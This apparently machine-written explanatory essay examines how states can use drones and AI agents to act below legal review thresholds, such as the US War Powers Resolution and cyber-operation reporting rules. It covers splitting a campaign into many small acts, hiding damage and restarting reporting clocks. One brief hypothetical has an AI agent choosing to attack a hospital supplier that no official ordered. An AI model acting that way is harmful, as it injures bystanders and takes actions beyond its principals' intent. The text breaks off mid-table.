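# AI and State Action Below the Thresholds for Legal and Political Review

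## What are review thresholds, and how can a state act below them?

A review threshold is a condition that an action must meet before a government has to notify anyone of it, get approval or a warrant, or carry out a legal review or treaty procedure. The War Powers Resolution, a US statute of 1973, sets one such threshold at "hostilities", which a president must end within 60 days if Congress has not authorised them. In the autumn of 2025 US forces bombed boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. By 2 November they had killed 65 people in 15 strikes, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. As the sixtieth day approached, a senior official argued that the strikes were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them from too far away for the boats' crews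 to endanger any American.

A state takes sub-threshold action when it harms, pressures or watches others without meeting a given review threshold. Such action is much older than AI, and the official's argument did not depend on AI. But many thresholds depend on things that software can reduce, such as the number of soldiers in danger, the amount of visible wreckage or the number of officials who have to know of a plan, so AI could let states do more without meeting them.

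### What thresholds measure

Nobody can review everything a state does. Congress cannot vote on every naval patrol, a judge cannot sign a warrant each time a police officer looks through a car window, and treaty partners lack the staff to inspect one another's every software update. The people who write laws and treaties therefore choose a sign that usually accompanies what they fear, and require review only when that sign appears. In 1973, Congress feared a president taking the country to war alone, as Nixon seemed to be doing by bombing Cambodia. Danger to American forces was then a reliable sign of such a war, because a president who wanted to bomb a country for months had to send aircrews, and the enemy would kill or capture some of them. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones made that sign less reliable long before AI could.

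How much further AI loosens such ties depends on what a threshold measures. Most measure one of six things.

| What the threshold measures | Example | What can stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| People put at risk | The US executive branch's definition of "hostilities": American units exchanging fire with hostile forces | A strike on people who cannot shoot back |
| Physical damage | An "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which lawyers judge largely by scale and effects | An intrusion that corrupts data and breaks nothing |
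| Duration | The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution | A campaign that stops on day 59 |
| The instrument | The duty in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare | Software that an army classes as a planning aid |
| Who acted | The War Powers Resolution, which applies to the US armed forces | The same strike by the CIA, which a separate law on covert action governs |
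| What reviewers can know | The 1972 SALT I agreement, which limited missile launchers because satellites could count them | Better guidance software inside the missile |

A single statute can combine several thresholds. The War Powers Resolution applies only to the armed forces and sets a 60-day limit for hostilities. It also requires a report when troops equipped for combat enter a foreign country, even if nobody is fighting. An operation can therefore fall below one threshold and meet another, so a claim that it is "below the threshold" needs to specify which one.

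The legislature does not always set the measures, either. The definition of hostilities as an exchange of fire dates to a letter that the State Department's legal adviser sent to Congress in 1975, two years after the law passed. According to Just Security, the House committee behind the law had meant something broader. Executive-branch lawyers made danger to American troops the measure, and this made drones much more important.

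### Four ways AI could keep an action below a threshold

Plummer (2025), in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, calls AI the "accelerant" of a contest that states already carry on through influence operations, economic coercion and cyber campaigns. Plummer, a former US defence official, argues the point without documenting it. How AI would accelerate the contest has to be inferred from what thresholds measure, and four ways look plausible.

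AI can replace personnel. Remote piloting already keeps pilots out of danger, so for thresholds based on risk to a state's own people, most of the change came before AI. But each remotely piloted aircraft still needs a crew to fly it, usually over a radio link that an enemy can jam. Software that navigates and picks targets by itself eases both limits and lets one operator supervise many aircraft. Unlike remote piloting, it also replaces people who might have refused an order, leaked it or testified about it afterwards.

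A state can avoid review by splitting one campaign into many small acts if reviewers judge each act separately. Suppose a law required the government to notify legislators of any cyber operation that does more than $10 million in damage. Two hundred operations that each do $1 million in damage would do $200 million in total without requiring any notice. Governments could always have done this in principle, but labour limited them because each operation needed specialists to study the target, break in and stay unnoticed. AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction) might supply that labour cheaply. The law can respond with aggregation, which means judging a series of acts together, but this helps only if reviewers know that the acts are part of the same campaign.

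A state can also get the effect it wants with less visible damage. To disrupt a rival's port, it could corrupt the scheduling data so that containers go to the wrong ships for a month, instead of bombing the cranes. A rule based on deaths and broken machinery clearly covers the bombing but may not cover the corrupted data. Corrupting the data takes detailed knowledge of the port's systems, which AI could make quicker to acquire. Similarly, an agency that can infer a person's movements from records it already holds may not need a new wiretap that would require a judge's approval.

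Finally, AI can obscure who acted or what they intended. States can use language models to write fluently in the language of a group they want to impersonate, which makes attribution harder, although they have long used criminals and front companies for the same purpose. The problem of intent is newer. If an official tells an AI agent to disrupt a rival's logistics, the agent might pick a firm that supplies hospitals because its network is the easiest to enter, even though no human ordered an attack on hospital supplies. If the law depends on what somebody intended, investigators will find a vague instruction and a log file that belongs to the government they are investigating.

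AI probably adds the least to replacing personnel, because drones had already done so much of it. It probably adds the most to splitting, which depends on large amounts of cheap skilled work that governments had no source of before AI agents.

The same tools could also work against sub-threshold action. Two hundred incidents can't be assessed together if nobody notices that they form one campaign, and AI is well suited to finding patterns across many incident reports. Plummer lists early warning, the protection of critical infrastructure and the detection of foreign disinformation among the uses of AI that the United States should encourage. These tools may not help everyone equally. A company or foreign government that suffers an intrusion has the evidence on its own computers and can use AI to analyze it at once, but a legislative committee that oversees its own country's spies can analyze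 only the records they hand over.

### Avoidance and drift

An action can fall below a threshold because someone deliberately avoided review or because the wording of the law is old. Deliberate avoidance means choosing a means of action, or a reading of the law, to escape review. The boat strikes look like an example. The White House reported the first strike to Congress under the War Powers Resolution on 4 September 2025, which started the 60-day clock. By press accounts, it took the position that the strikes were not hostilities only as the 60 days were running out. That timing is the best evidence of motive, but it is evidence about the lawyers' decisions rather than the technology, since the drones did not change during that period.

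Drift can happen without anyone intending to exempt a new tool, when old wording fails to cover it. The test for "combat-equipped" troops is an example. The executive branch defines such troops as those with crew-served weapons, such as mortars and machine guns that take more than one person to operate. That was a reasonable way to identify a unit that had come to fight. But a small detachment with several hundred attack drones, each of which one soldier can launch, may have more firepower than a mortar platoon and yet, on a literal reading of the definition, have no crew-served weapons.

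A legislature can fix drift by updating a definition, but a new definition helps less against avoidance, because the lawyers who stretched the old one will try to stretch the new one too. Drift can also turn into avoidance once a planner notices the gap in the definition and starts choosing equipment that fits it.

### The grey zone

Strategists call much of this activity the grey zone, meaning hostile competition between states that goes beyond ordinary diplomacy but falls short of open armed conflict. Commentators often apply the term to China's moves against weaker claimants in the South China Sea. Stoker and Whiteside (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, found the earliest use of the phrase in this sense in a 1995 article on international law. The Pentagon used the phrase "ambiguous gray area" in its 2010 strategy review, and Japan used "grey zone" in its defence guidelines for disputes over territory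 and economic interests that do not escalate into war.

The term "grey zone" became common only in 2015, after General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, took the idea to Congress. A white paper from his command that September, excerpted in *Defining the Gray Zone Challenge* (Maxwell, 2015), defined grey-zone challenges as interactions that "fall between the traditional war and peace duality". It described them as marked by ambiguity about the nature of the conflict, opacity about the parties, or uncertainty about which policies and laws apply. The white paper included non-state groups as well as states, so its grey zone is much broader than competition between governments.

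Stoker and Whiteside would like to abolish the term "grey zone". They argue that it describes nothing new, since the Nazis undermined Austria and Czechoslovakia by subversion before the Second World War. They also object that the term has no clear upper limit. The political scientist Michael Mazarr, whose *Mastering the Gray Zone* they treat as the key academic text, puts the grey zone below "major war", and one academic definition of major war is an operation with more than 50,000 US troops and at least 1,000 battle deaths. Stoker and Whiteside call that definition arbitrary and complain that it depends on the means a state uses. Uncrewed forces strengthen that complaint, because a country could wreck another's power grid with drones without coming near the troop count.

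The term "grey zone" still seems useful as a label for a kind of rivalry, but it is a poor guide to what the law requires, because an act in the grey zone can cross a review threshold and an act of open armed conflict can stay below one. The Trump administration held that the United States was in an armed conflict with the alleged smugglers but that attacks on them were not hostilities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, the Justice Department's opinion also placed that armed conflict below the level of a "war".

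### AI agents and uncrewed forces in late 2026

How much of this AI can do now depends first on how long a task an AI agent can finish alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of largely software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In METR's original plot, the best models' time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models are still improving fast and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.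 These findings don't cover what intelligence agencies run in private.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

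For sub-threshold action, the success rate matters at least as much as the length of the task. A government that splits a campaign into hundreds of cheap intrusions can tolerate half of them failing if the failures do not expose it, but those odds are too poor for a single deniable operation, because exposure may trigger the review the government hoped to avoid. Nobody has good figures for higher success rates. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. METR also noted that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration.

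AI models do worse at tasks where success is hard to check. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. It is easier to check whether a model has broken into a network than whether it has correctly judged how a rival government will take the intrusion.

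Uncrewed forces are growing separately. An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether a human pilots it remotely or it runs autonomously. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

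A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo schedules talks with Congress on the command's powers by the end of December. If no legislation follows, it says, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so some of the work could go ahead without a new law. The memo's mission statement refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, so the command's name does not reliably indicate how autonomous its weapons will be.

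Most of the drone precedents involve remote piloting, not AI decisions. The official's statement on the boat strikes, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, mentions unmanned aircraft and their distance from the boats, but not AI. The Predator drones that struck Libya in 2011, in an operation the Obama administration also held not to be hostilities, had human crews at ground stations who flew them and fired their missiles. An autonomous weapon system would be a different case because it selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

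## When does an uncrewed military operation need a legislature's approval?

In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Justice Department lawyers have developed a test for which operations are big enough to count as war and so need approval before they start. The War Powers Resolution, with its 60-day limit, applies once an operation has begun. It can require the president to end an operation even if it was too small to count as a war.

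Neither rule mentions uncrewed weapons. But executive-branch lawyers now interpret both largely by how much danger American personnel face, so an operation that endangers no Americans may fall outside both.

### The War Powers Resolution step by step

A president who sends US armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report it to Congress within 48 hours. Sending combat-equipped troops into a foreign country also requires a report, but only a report of hostilities starts the 60-day clock. Presidents therefore usually avoid saying which kind of report they are making, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026).

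The 60-day limit runs from the day the president submits the report or should have submitted it, so in principle a president gains no time by not reporting. The operation must end after 60 days even if Congress does not vote to end it. The Washington Stand (2026) lists the exceptions: Congress authorises the operation, extends the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the United States.

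The president can take up to 30 more days only by certifying in writing that the safety of US forces requires their continued use while they withdraw, as POGO's *Trump Must Justify Iran War to Congress Now* explains. This is narrower than the general extension that press accounts often describe. The condition is hard to meet with uncrewed aircraft flying from a distant ship, because nobody needs protection during the withdrawal.

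The 1973 law also let Congress stop an operation before the 60 days were up if a majority in each chamber passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot make binding decisions that bypass the president in this way. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 can keep an operation going.

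The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, tested this procedure more than any earlier conflict. On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed, directing President Trump to halt military action. It was the first concurrent resolution of this kind to pass both chambers. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) quotes a White House official who dismissed it as having no force of law. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026), by Anderson, a legal scholar at the Brookings Institution, argues that such resolutions can still have legal effects.

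Later votes did not stop the war either. On 23 July the House passed another resolution by 214 to 208, but the Senate rejected a similar one by 47 to 49, according to CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions* (2026). The Senate rejected another by 49 to 50 on 24 September, according to DeCamp's *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Anderson (2026) concluded in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will fall far short of the votes needed to override a veto. The war was still going on when he wrote on 24 November.

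No court had stopped the Iran war either. Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, reports that NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, sued in September to have the war declared unconstitutional. It is unclear who has the right to bring such a suit. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, writes that American judges ruled on several war-powers disputes before 1866 but have mostly avoided them since 1945, and concludes that the War Powers Resolution now works mainly as a minimal reporting requirement.

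### The Justice Department's test for "war"

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds the executive branch, has its own test for whether a president may start an operation without Congress's approval. The test dates from a 1994 opinion on sending troops to Haiti. The office asks whether the operation serves a national interest, which it almost always finds, and whether its nature, scope and duration make it a "war in the constitutional sense". According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, the office's lawyers consider the type of forces, the enemy, the likely casualties, the risk of escalation and how long the fighting is expected to last.

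Ground troops weigh heavily in deciding whether an operation is a "war" because they are hard to withdraw once fighting starts. A president who has already sent them could leave Congress with no real choice about whether to fight. A drone campaign seldom creates that problem, since the president can stop flying the drones at any time.

The office's memo on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 shows how large an operation can fall below this threshold. The plan involved bombing, ground troops and more than 150 aircraft, with as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. The lawyers still thought that losing the entire strike force would not cause enough casualties to make the operation a war in the constitutional sense, citing the 40,934 US casualties in Vietnam as a comparison. They set aside the risk of escalation because officials assured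 them that there was no plan for responding to heavy losses or to unrest in Venezuela. Just Security objects that this rewards a government for failing to plan. Earlier opinions had treated careful planning as a reason to think an operation would stay limited.

If that operation was not a war, an uncrewed campaign could hardly become one through American casualties. To count as a war, it would have to be very long or carry an obvious risk of escalation. So in practice, the legal limit on such a campaign depends mostly on what "hostilities" means in the War Powers Resolution.

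### Five readings of "hostilities"

The House committee that drafted the War Powers Resolution changed "armed conflict" to "hostilities", which it considered broader. Its 1973 report counts a standoff as hostilities even if no one has fired, as long as there is an obvious and immediate danger of armed conflict. On this reading, a president might have to report armed drones circling a rival's warships even if neither side had fired.

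The State Department's 1975 letter narrowed "hostilities" to exchanges of fire between American and hostile units. It considered hostilities imminent when US forces faced a serious risk from hostile fire. Taken literally, an exchange of fire requires both sides to shoot, but for decades presidents did not read the definition that strictly.

The Obama administration came closer to doing so in 2011. It had reported the US part in NATO's air campaign in Libya to Congress, and as the 60 days ran out it decided that the operation was no longer hostilities, although the Office of Legal Counsel disagreed. The administration relied on four factors together:

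- The mission was limited, with US forces supporting NATO in carrying out a UN Security Council resolution.
- US forces faced little danger, partly because there were no ground troops.
- The risk of escalation was low, again because there were no ground troops.
- The means were limited to suppressing air defences and to some strikes by Predator drones.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected this argument with votes from both parties. It approved legislation stating that the Libya operations, including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", were hostilities. The legislation never became law, but it is the clearest rejection by a congressional committee of the idea that drone strikes fall outside the Resolution.

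In November 2025 the Trump administration used only one of the four Libya factors. It argued that the boat strikes were not hostilities because they did not involve "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". It therefore did not need to cite a UN resolution or an allied mission.

That reading has allowed a long campaign. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that the United States had disclosed 73 boat strikes by 30 November 2026, and cites death tolls of at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least 249 from UPI. After another strike in early December, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the toll at 248 or more. Only 15 of those 73 strikes took place before the original 60-day limit ran out. If the strikes were hostilities, the other 58, nearly four-fifths,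 would have been unlawful without a vote of Congress.

The administration argued differently about Iran. In a letter to Congress on 1 May 2026, the sixtieth day after his first report, Trump accepted that hostilities had begun on 28 February but said they "have terminated". He cited a ceasefire of 7 April and wrote that there had been no exchange of fire since. The day before, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", as Reason's *Trump had 60 days to end the Iran war* (2026) reports.

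The fighting had not completely stopped. The US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and the US government has long treated a blockade as an act of war. On 19 April a destroyer fired on and disabled the Iranian vessel Toushka, which Marines then seized. The ship did not fire back, so one could defend the letter by arguing that there was no "exchange". That defence became much harder on 4 May, when US forces shot down Iranian missiles and drones and destroyed six speedboats. The next day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, told reporters that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

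### Is the executive branch's reading defensible?

Congress could have written the committee's explanation of "hostilities" into the statute as a definition, but it enacted only the word. Two years later, the State Department gave Congress a narrower definition. Congress has never overruled that definition by law, although presidents of both parties have relied on it. Just Security, which rejects the narrow reading, concedes that Congress would have a much stronger case if it had written a definition.

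The rest of the statute also offers some support for the executive branch's position. It refers to forces being "introduced" into hostilities, which suggests people entering a dangerous place. The 30-day extension is for getting forces out safely, which suggests the drafters were thinking of troops who might be trapped. If the purpose was to prevent another Vietnam, where the presence of troops became a reason to send more, an operation that puts no U.S. personnel in danger does not create the problem Congress was trying to solve.

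The sponsors of the War Powers Resolution were reacting to Nixon's air campaign in Cambodia as well as to the war in Vietnam. Representative Clement Zablocki, one of the law's main architects, recalled that the administration's insistence on bombing Cambodia whatever Congress thought had helped the bill pass. Just Security argued in its 2025 article on the boat strikes that it would be strange if those legislators had written a law that left out air strikes. The example does not settle the question for drones, because Nixon's aircrews were in danger, but it shows that Congress was worried about more than ground troops.

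Presidents' own conduct is stronger evidence, because they have reported strikes as hostilities even when American personnel faced little danger. Clinton did so for the 1998 cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, Obama for strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump for strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Trump also reported the first boat strike in September 2025. No US troops had entered another country's territory, so the only ground for that report was that the strike counted as hostilities.

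In 2019 Congress passed a resolution that treated refuelling Saudi-led coalition aircraft over Yemen as hostilities, and in 2020 it passed one that treated the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani the same way, as FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, points out. Trump vetoed both, so neither changed the law, but their passage makes it hard to argue that Congress accepted the 1975 definition.

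A more radical argument is that the time limit does not bind the president at all. In defending the boat strikes, the administration cited a 1984 opinion by Theodore Olson, then an assistant attorney general, who wrote that the executive branch had never accepted the Resolution as a binding definition of the president's authority, according to Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits*. In 1980, however, the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that Congress may generally impose a 60-day limit, and in 2011 the Obama administration expressly declined to challenge the Resolution's constitutionality. The narrow reading of "hostilities" has probably been so useful because it is easier for a president to argue that an operation falls outside the term than to defy the whole statute.

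The arguments against the executive branch's narrow reading of the statute seem clearly stronger than the arguments for it. That reading has prevailed because Congress lacks the votes to enforce another one and judges have been unwilling to do so.

### Restarting the clock

A president can accept that strikes are hostilities and still avoid the 60-day limit by treating each clash as a separate event. Each clash gets its own report and its own 60 days, so if each is over within hours, none reaches the limit. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami-slicing".

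During the Tanker War of 1987–88, when US and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly in the Persian Gulf, the Reagan administration pioneered the practice of treating each clash as a separate event. For at least ten months, its reports to Congress sometimes noted that it considered the matter closed, and then another clash followed. Yet when Iran later sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over attacks on its oil platforms, American lawyers argued that the judges should assess the US response against Iran's "recurring pattern of attacks" and not just the most recent one. The government thus counted the clashes together to justify more force, even though it had avoided doing so when that would have required a vote in Congress.

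Other presidents have used the method since. In August and September 2014 the Obama administration sent Congress almost weekly reports on air strikes against the Islamic State, then switched to arguing that a 2001 law against the perpetrators of the September 11 attacks had authorised the campaign. Between October 2023 and January 2024 the Biden administration reported its strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria as separate incidents.

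Trump did the same with Iran in July 2026. The two countries had signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but then Iran fired on ships in the Strait of Hormuz and US forces struck back. According to The Daily Wire (2026), Trump notified Congress on 10 July that operations had resumed three days earlier, which on the administration's theory opened a new 60-day period. POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped* argues that the 60-day period could not restart because the fighting had never durably ended. Even on the administration's theory, the second period ended in early September, more than two months before Anderson described the war as ongoing.

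A government can report operations separately in good faith. Just Security accepts that the first reports on the Islamic State in 2014 were made this way, since protecting a dam and relieving a besieged mountain were different missions. But the War Powers Resolution has no rule for when separate incidents become one campaign. Such a rule could depend on whether the enemy, place and purpose are the same, and on how much time passes between strikes. Without one, a government nearing its time limit decides for itself when the limit restarts.

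### A hypothetical: 40 strikes in 100 days

Suppose a president orders strikes on an armed group in a country that the United States is not fighting. Uncrewed aircraft take off from a ship far outside the range of the group's weapons, and their pilots sit in Nevada. The first strike is on day 1 and another follows every two and a half days, so the fortieth comes on day 99. Nobody fires at an American, and Congress has not authorised any of the strikes.

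If the strikes are hostilities, the first report is due on day 3 and the 60-day limit expires on day 63. By then the president has carried out 25 strikes, and the other 15 need Congress's approval. The president cannot use the 30-day extension because there are no forces in danger to withdraw.

| Reading | Are these strikes hostilities? | Strikes possible without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| House report, 1973 | Yes, from day 1 | 25 |
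| State Department letter, 1975 | No, because nobody exchanges fire with US units | 40 |
| Libya factors, 2011 | Arguable | 25 or 40 |
| Boat-strike claim, 2025 | No, because no Americans are in danger | 40 |
| Iran letter, 2026 | Yes, until the president declares them over | 40, if the president declares a ceasefire before day 63 and later reports new hostilities |
| A separate report for each strike | Yes, 40 separate times | 40 |

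A lawyer applying the Libya factors could write the opinion either way. Americans are safe and the means are limited, as in 2011. But the United States is acting alone, without a UN resolution, and the risk of escalation depends on whether the armed group has a powerful ally.

In this example, moving the ship could matter more to the legal answer than killing hundreds more people on shore. If the president ordered 400 strikes instead of 40, the answer under the 2025 claim would stay the same, because no Americans would be in danger. But if the ship moved within range of the group's missiles, its crew would face a serious risk from hostile fire. Hostilities would then be imminent even by the 1975 definition, and a 60-day clock would start.

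How the president avoids the vote also affects what Congress learns. If the president reports each strike separately, legislators receive 40 notices and can see a campaign taking shape. If the president maintains that the strikes are not hostilities, the Resolution may require only one report, or none.

### What AI adds once the crew has gone

If the law is read to depend only on danger to Americans, AI changes little, because drone pilots are already out of range. The Americans at risk in a drone campaign are mostly those who launch, repair and guard the aircraft, often from ships or bases that an enemy can hit. Thirteen US service members had died in the war with Iran by early May 2026. More automation could reduce the number of people at such bases, but longer-range drones would probably do more to keep them out of reach, and range depends more on engines and fuel than on AI.

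AI has a greater effect on how much force a president can use in 60 days. The War Powers Resolution limits operations by days, not by strikes or deaths. If software helps a military find targets faster and lets each operator supervise many aircraft, the 40 strikes in the hypothetical might take one week instead of 14. The campaign would then end within the 60 days, even under the broad reading from 1973. Congress chose the time limit for the pace of war in 1973, and the same limit allows more destruction as that pace increases.

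Autonomy also makes it less clear what it means to "introduce" forces into hostilities. FCNL describes an argument that forces already in an area when fighting breaks out were never introduced into it. A related theory comes from a 1980 Office of Legal Counsel opinion, which suggested that strictly defensive action might not count as an introduction. The Biden administration relied on that theory during its campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, according to Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*. Brookings adds that a newer law requires the government to report defensive attacks even when they do not trigger the War Powers Resolution's time limit.

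A government could keep uncrewed boats on permanent patrol in a disputed strait, with software that returns fire when it detects an attack. Each clash would begin with the other side's action, or at least with the software's classification of that action, and no official would have decided to enter hostilities that day. The government could call each clash defensive and separate from the others. The patrol might fight for a year without the government's lawyers accepting that any clash was an introduction into hostilities. This scenario is speculative, but each legal argument in it has a precedent.

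Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, raised a similar concern about cyber weapons, which have their own reporting statutes, in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020). Deeks warned that autonomous tools could bring a state close to armed conflict without advance notice. Decisions would shift from foreign and justice ministries towards defence ministries, which set the tools up beforehand. In Deeks's account, legislatures were already losing influence because small operations are harder for the public to detect and don't need the broad political support that large ones need. The same reasoning applies to uncrewed boats, though a sunken ship is usually easier to notice than a network intrusion.

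A more basic question is whether machines are "Armed Forces" at all. The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen addressed this in a 2015 article, *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, arguing that the statute's main terms fit badly with technologies that let a president use force without sending people. The statute's text gives some support to the view that only people count, because it defines the introduction of armed forces to include assigning "members" of those forces to accompany foreign troops.

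Uncrewed machines probably count as part of the armed forces when the armed forces operate them. US law defines the armed forces as organisations, such as the Army and the Navy, and a navy that sends an uncrewed warship into battle is using its forces in any ordinary sense. Past practice supports this reading. The missiles that hit Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 carried no Americans, yet President Clinton reported the strikes to Congress. Sailors fired those missiles from nearby ships, however, so the precedent is weaker for a weapon that was put in place months earlier and whose software determined when it fired. A president could argue that no report was required, but the argument would be fairly weak.

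### Germany, Britain and France

Other legislatures use different triggers, some of which do not depend on sending people into danger. Germany's is the strictest. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the Bundestag must approve a deployment of armed forces abroad in advance. An operation counts as a deployment if German soldiers are involved in armed operations or should be expected to be, even if the soldiers are not in danger and the operation is small. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the need for approval does not depend on whether a deployment is warlike.

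The hypothetical campaign would therefore probably need the Bundestag's approval before the first strike if German soldiers piloted the drones, even from a base in Germany. The soldiers would be taking part in an armed operation abroad, which is the test in the definition, although a lawyer could object that none of them had left Germany. If the weapons were autonomous, soldiers would be less directly involved, but they would still take part by preparing and launching them.

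The German rules are more vulnerable for small and urgent deployments. Under a simplified procedure, the Bundestag's consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a full vote within seven days. The deployment must be of minor importance, involve few soldiers and not be part of a war. An uncrewed force easily meets the condition on soldiers, whatever its firepower. In an emergency, the government may also act first and seek approval afterwards. Under the 2015 ruling, if an urgent operation ends before the Bundestag can consider it, the government must inform the members but does not need their vote. Fast uncrewed operations would fit that exception more often than slow crewed ones, provided there was a real emergency.

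Britain has no statute on the subject. Ministers deploy the armed forces under the Crown's historic power, and Parliament's role rests on a convention that grew out of the 2003 vote on invading Iraq. The government's 2011 Cabinet Manual describes the convention as giving the House of Commons a chance to debate "before troops were committed", except in an emergency. Read literally, "troops" would exclude drones. But governments have also asked for votes on air campaigns with no ground troops. The Commons refused to support strikes on Syria in 2013, by 285 votes to 272, and approved strikes on the Islamic State there in December 2015.

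In August 2015, when the Commons had authorised strikes only in Iraq, a Royal Air Force Reaper drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, told the Commons the following month and justified the strike as self-defence. But crewed aircraft have also gone into action without a prior vote, against Syria in 2018 and against the Houthis in 2024. The exception for urgent action is therefore a bigger weakness in the British convention than its use of the word "troops".

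In France, Article 35 of the Constitution requires the government to inform Parliament within three days of the start of an intervention by the armed forces abroad. Parliament may debate the intervention but does not vote on it at that stage. If it lasts more than four months, the government must ask Parliament to authorise its continuation. The article does not mention soldiers or danger, so replacing pilots with software would not obviously let a government avoid these requirements. A short campaign could still avoid a vote. If a government carried out forty strikes in 100 days, it would have to inform Parliament by the third day, but the campaign would end about three weeks before any vote was due.

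## Which cyber operations must be reported to legislators, and what changes when AI agents run them?

Cyber operations rarely put American personnel within an enemy's reach, so under the executive branch's interpretation they will hardly ever count as "hostilities", let alone as a war that needs Congress's approval. Congress has written separate rules for cyber operations, which require the government to tell certain committees about an operation, usually afterwards, but give those committees no veto. Which committee learns of an operation, and how soon, depends mainly on who carries it out and how risky the military thinks it is.

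### Covert action and "traditional military activity"

The oldest of these rules covers covert action, which US law defines as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. The president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours, but a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. The government must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two committees, eight people in all.

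The definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities", and for years it was unclear whether secret hacking by the armed forces counted as such. Lawyers usually took the phrase to mean operations under a military commander in connection with a war that was under way or expected. A hidden intrusion into the network of a country at peace with the United States does not fit that description well. In the defence act for fiscal year 2012, Congress affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct offensive cyber operations when the president directs it to. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, these operations were subject to the same legal rules as conventional weapons, including the War Powers Resolution.

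The defence act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018, settled the question. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace now counts as a traditional military activity if it serves one of three purposes. One of these is to carry out a military plan "as directed by the President or the Secretary", so an order from the defence secretary is almost enough to qualify an operation. The armed forces can therefore hack in secret without a presidential finding and without notifying the intelligence committees. They must instead brief the defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber) once a quarter.

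Suppose the United States wants to corrupt the scheduling data of a rival's port and keep its role secret. The effect on the port could be the same in all three cases below.

| Who does it | Who approves it | Which legislators learn of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA | The president, in a written finding | The intelligence committees, normally before it starts |
| US Cyber Command, at low estimated risk | The defence secretary or a delegate | The defence committees, at the next quarterly briefing |
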